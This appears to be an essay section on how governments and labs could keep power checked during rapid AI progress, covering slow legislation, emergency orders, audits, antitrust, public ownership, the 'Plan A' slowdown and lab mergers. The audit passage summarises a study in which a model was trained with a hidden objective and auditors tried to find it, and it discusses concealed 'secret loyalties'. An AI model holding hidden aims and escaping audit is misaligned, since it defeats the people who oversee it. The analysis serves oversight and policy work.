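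Even slow AI progress can move faster than a court case. The American government sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. In his September 2025 decision on remedies, the judge wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case.

Congress has not yet passed the SAFE AI Act, so the Act's 18-month period has not begun. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026. The legislation would require labs to have safety plans and report incidents, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

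Other bills have also moved slowly. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Putting a law into effect can also take time. California adopted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and more than a year later the state still faced choices about how to apply it, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

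By contrast, South Korea's parliament needed less than three hours to act, because it already had the power to end martial law. The American government stopped sales of Fable 5 with one letter, and in early December 2026 the White House gave frontier labs until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Governments can use an existing power within hours but usually need years to create a new one. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments prepare their responses before an intelligence explosion and activate them when the evidence warrants it.

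Another way to deal with slow institutions is to make companies wait for them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a lab could release an advanced model, so the model would stay off the market for as long as the review took. But the lab could keep using it for research in the meantime, unless the rules also covered internal use.

The powers that work fastest mostly belong to presidents and ministers, so using them risks concentrating power in the executive. A legislature could reduce this risk by making each emergency order expire after a month unless lawmakers renewed it. If AI capability doubled every month, lawmakers would then review each order once per doubling.

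### Which safeguards work at which speed

Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve and what goes wrong with their internal systems. In a slow takeoff, quarterly reports would give officials a good picture. If capability doubled monthly, a lab's AI could be eight times as capable by the next report. Regulators would then need inspectors inside the lab, like those at American nuclear power stations.

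It also matters who receives the information. If labs report only to the government, it can monitor them, but nobody else will have the information needed to monitor the government.

**Shared access for courts, legislatures and rivals.** A lab could give a parliament or a court its best model within a day, since this requires no new factories. Shared access could work even in a fast takeoff if the parties had agreed to it beforehand and the recipients' staff knew how to use the model. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI tools to strengthen the checks between their branches, and that citizens' groups get systems good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

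Sharing also has risks. More users mean more chances for someone to steal a model or misuse it. And if the lab can switch off a parliament's AI, the parliament may hesitate to investigate the lab.

**Audits for hidden loyalties.** In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Auditors therefore need much more access than ordinary customers have.

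Using several auditors helps if their methods differ. If three independent auditors each had a 60 percent chance of finding a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one would find it is 94 percent. If they all used the same method, three audits might be no better than one. Speed matters too, because an audit that takes three months is of limited use if the lab replaces its model every month. Nobody has shown that auditors could find a loyalty hidden by an AI much more capable than their own.

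Antitrust authorities can't break up a company quickly enough to help in a fast takeoff. They can block a merger between two leading labs much more quickly, because companies generally have to wait at least 30 days before completing a large deal. Antitrust law can also hinder a slowdown, because labs that privately agreed to one might be breaking the law.

**Public or broad ownership.** Setting up a fund that owns part of the AI industry takes years. Alaska created a fund for its oil money in 1976 and paid the first dividend to residents in 1982. Once a fund exists, it can work at any takeoff speed, because its shares gain value along with the companies.

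Alaska's experience also shows that a dividend can be a weak source of power. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the payment depended on the normal budget process. If people held shares themselves, they could also vote on how the companies were run.

Most of these safeguards work best if they exist before anyone needs them. RAND's model of economic leads also favoured acting early.

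### Who gains if AI slows down

Governments could also slow AI down to give these checks more time. The most detailed proposal, Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence by ten years. Without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in its scenario. The delay would include two presidential elections and leave time for an antitrust case as long as Google's.

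Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, describes a plan for the United States and China to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raised together. In the mid-2030s, progress would pause at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on making AI safe. Labs would also have to publish their research methods.

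Kokotajlo, one of its authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he expects the plan's openness and slower progress to let more companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Outsiders could also examine how a company had trained its AI, which would make secret loyalties harder to hide.

Slowing AI may protect whoever is ahead, as critics often object, depending on what the rules limit. If one lab is a year ahead of another and both have to stop at the same ceiling, the second lab reaches it a year later and the lead is gone. A limit on growth, however, can preserve a lead. If every country may double its computing power once a year, a country that starts with ten times as many chips as another will still have ten times as many after five years.

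Plan A contains both kinds of limit, so it would probably do more to equalise the quality of AI than the number of copies each country can run. It could also shut out new companies, which would need inspected data centres and permits for chips. Today's labs might lose their leads over one another but face less competition from new ones.

China would gain from the plan because it is behind and the plan would enforce a tie. Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI and not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, because authoritarian governments could use the best models for automated repression. As a leading American lab, Anthropic would benefit from this policy, but the danger it describes is real, and spreading AI among more governments does little for people whose own government uses it against them.

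Plan A would also give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of control. They would set the ceiling, send the inspectors and have ways to destroy each other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but their status would be vague, somewhere between voter and observer.

Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that public scrutiny would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He expects power to be less concentrated under Plan A than under the alternatives his team considered, but he doesn't promise that it will be less concentrated than today. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Most of the rest would depend on a state dividend.

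Some people would go further and restrict the publication of AI research. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040* suggests that American and Chinese officials could watch each other's labs while keeping new discoveries secret from everyone else. Another asks what would then stop both governments from secretly running a very efficient new AI. A slowdown that kept research secret would concentrate power much more than Plan A's public one, although publishing everything helps small groups learn dangerous methods.

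The greatest risk may be that the agreement collapses. Astral Codex Ten notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Kokotajlo warns that if Plan A broke down after several years, countries would resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so the takeoff would be faster than the one they had avoided. The plan would therefore have them destroy the data centres built since the agreement, which a government might find very hard to accept once its economy depended on them.

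The plan estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it or something similar will happen, and Kokotajlo doubts that the leading labs would accept it voluntarily. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress have rejected the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If AI progress stalled on its own, a slowdown might delay useful inventions for no benefit. One Astral Codex Ten reader replied that power could become extremely concentrated even without superintelligence, but wished the plan had said more about what to do if AI stopped improving itself.

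Governments could also take smaller steps, such as limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, as Chan and colleagues suggest. The draft SAFE AI Act would allow such limits. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite, which is easy to imagine after the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic. A published limit that applied to every large lab and could be appealed in court would leave less room for favouritism than having officials approve each model separately.

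The argument for slowing down is therefore strongest in countries where courts, elections and a free press already work, because they can use the extra years. Slowing down also spreads power more widely if it lets those who are behind catch up and if the public can see what the labs and the inspectors are doing.

### Merging the labs into one project

A government could also slow the race at home by merging its leading labs. Suppose two American labs are one month apart and the best Chinese lab is eight months behind them. If the leading American lab pauses for more than a month to test its AI, the other overtakes it. A merged project could pause for almost eight months and still be ahead of China. It might also be easier to protect from spies, since the government would have only one organisation to guard.

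But merging would remove several checks. Customers and the army could no longer turn to another American supplier, and researchers who objected to their orders could not move to a competitor. Auditors would lose their best tool for finding secret loyalties, which is an AI of similar quality from a different lab. Anyone who wanted to control American AI would need to win over only one group of leaders.

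The case for merging AI projects is strongest in a fast takeoff, when a pause of a few months could matter most for safety. Merging is also most dangerous then, because outsiders would have no time to build a rival or change the merged project's leadership. In a slow takeoff there is less need to merge, and a merged project meant to be temporary would have many years to become permanent.

A government could get some of the same benefits without a merger by requiring all its leading labs to pause at the same point. It could then let each lab's AI help inspect the others' models. The labs would have a commercial reason to find each other's faults, and the government would not be the only one to know about them.
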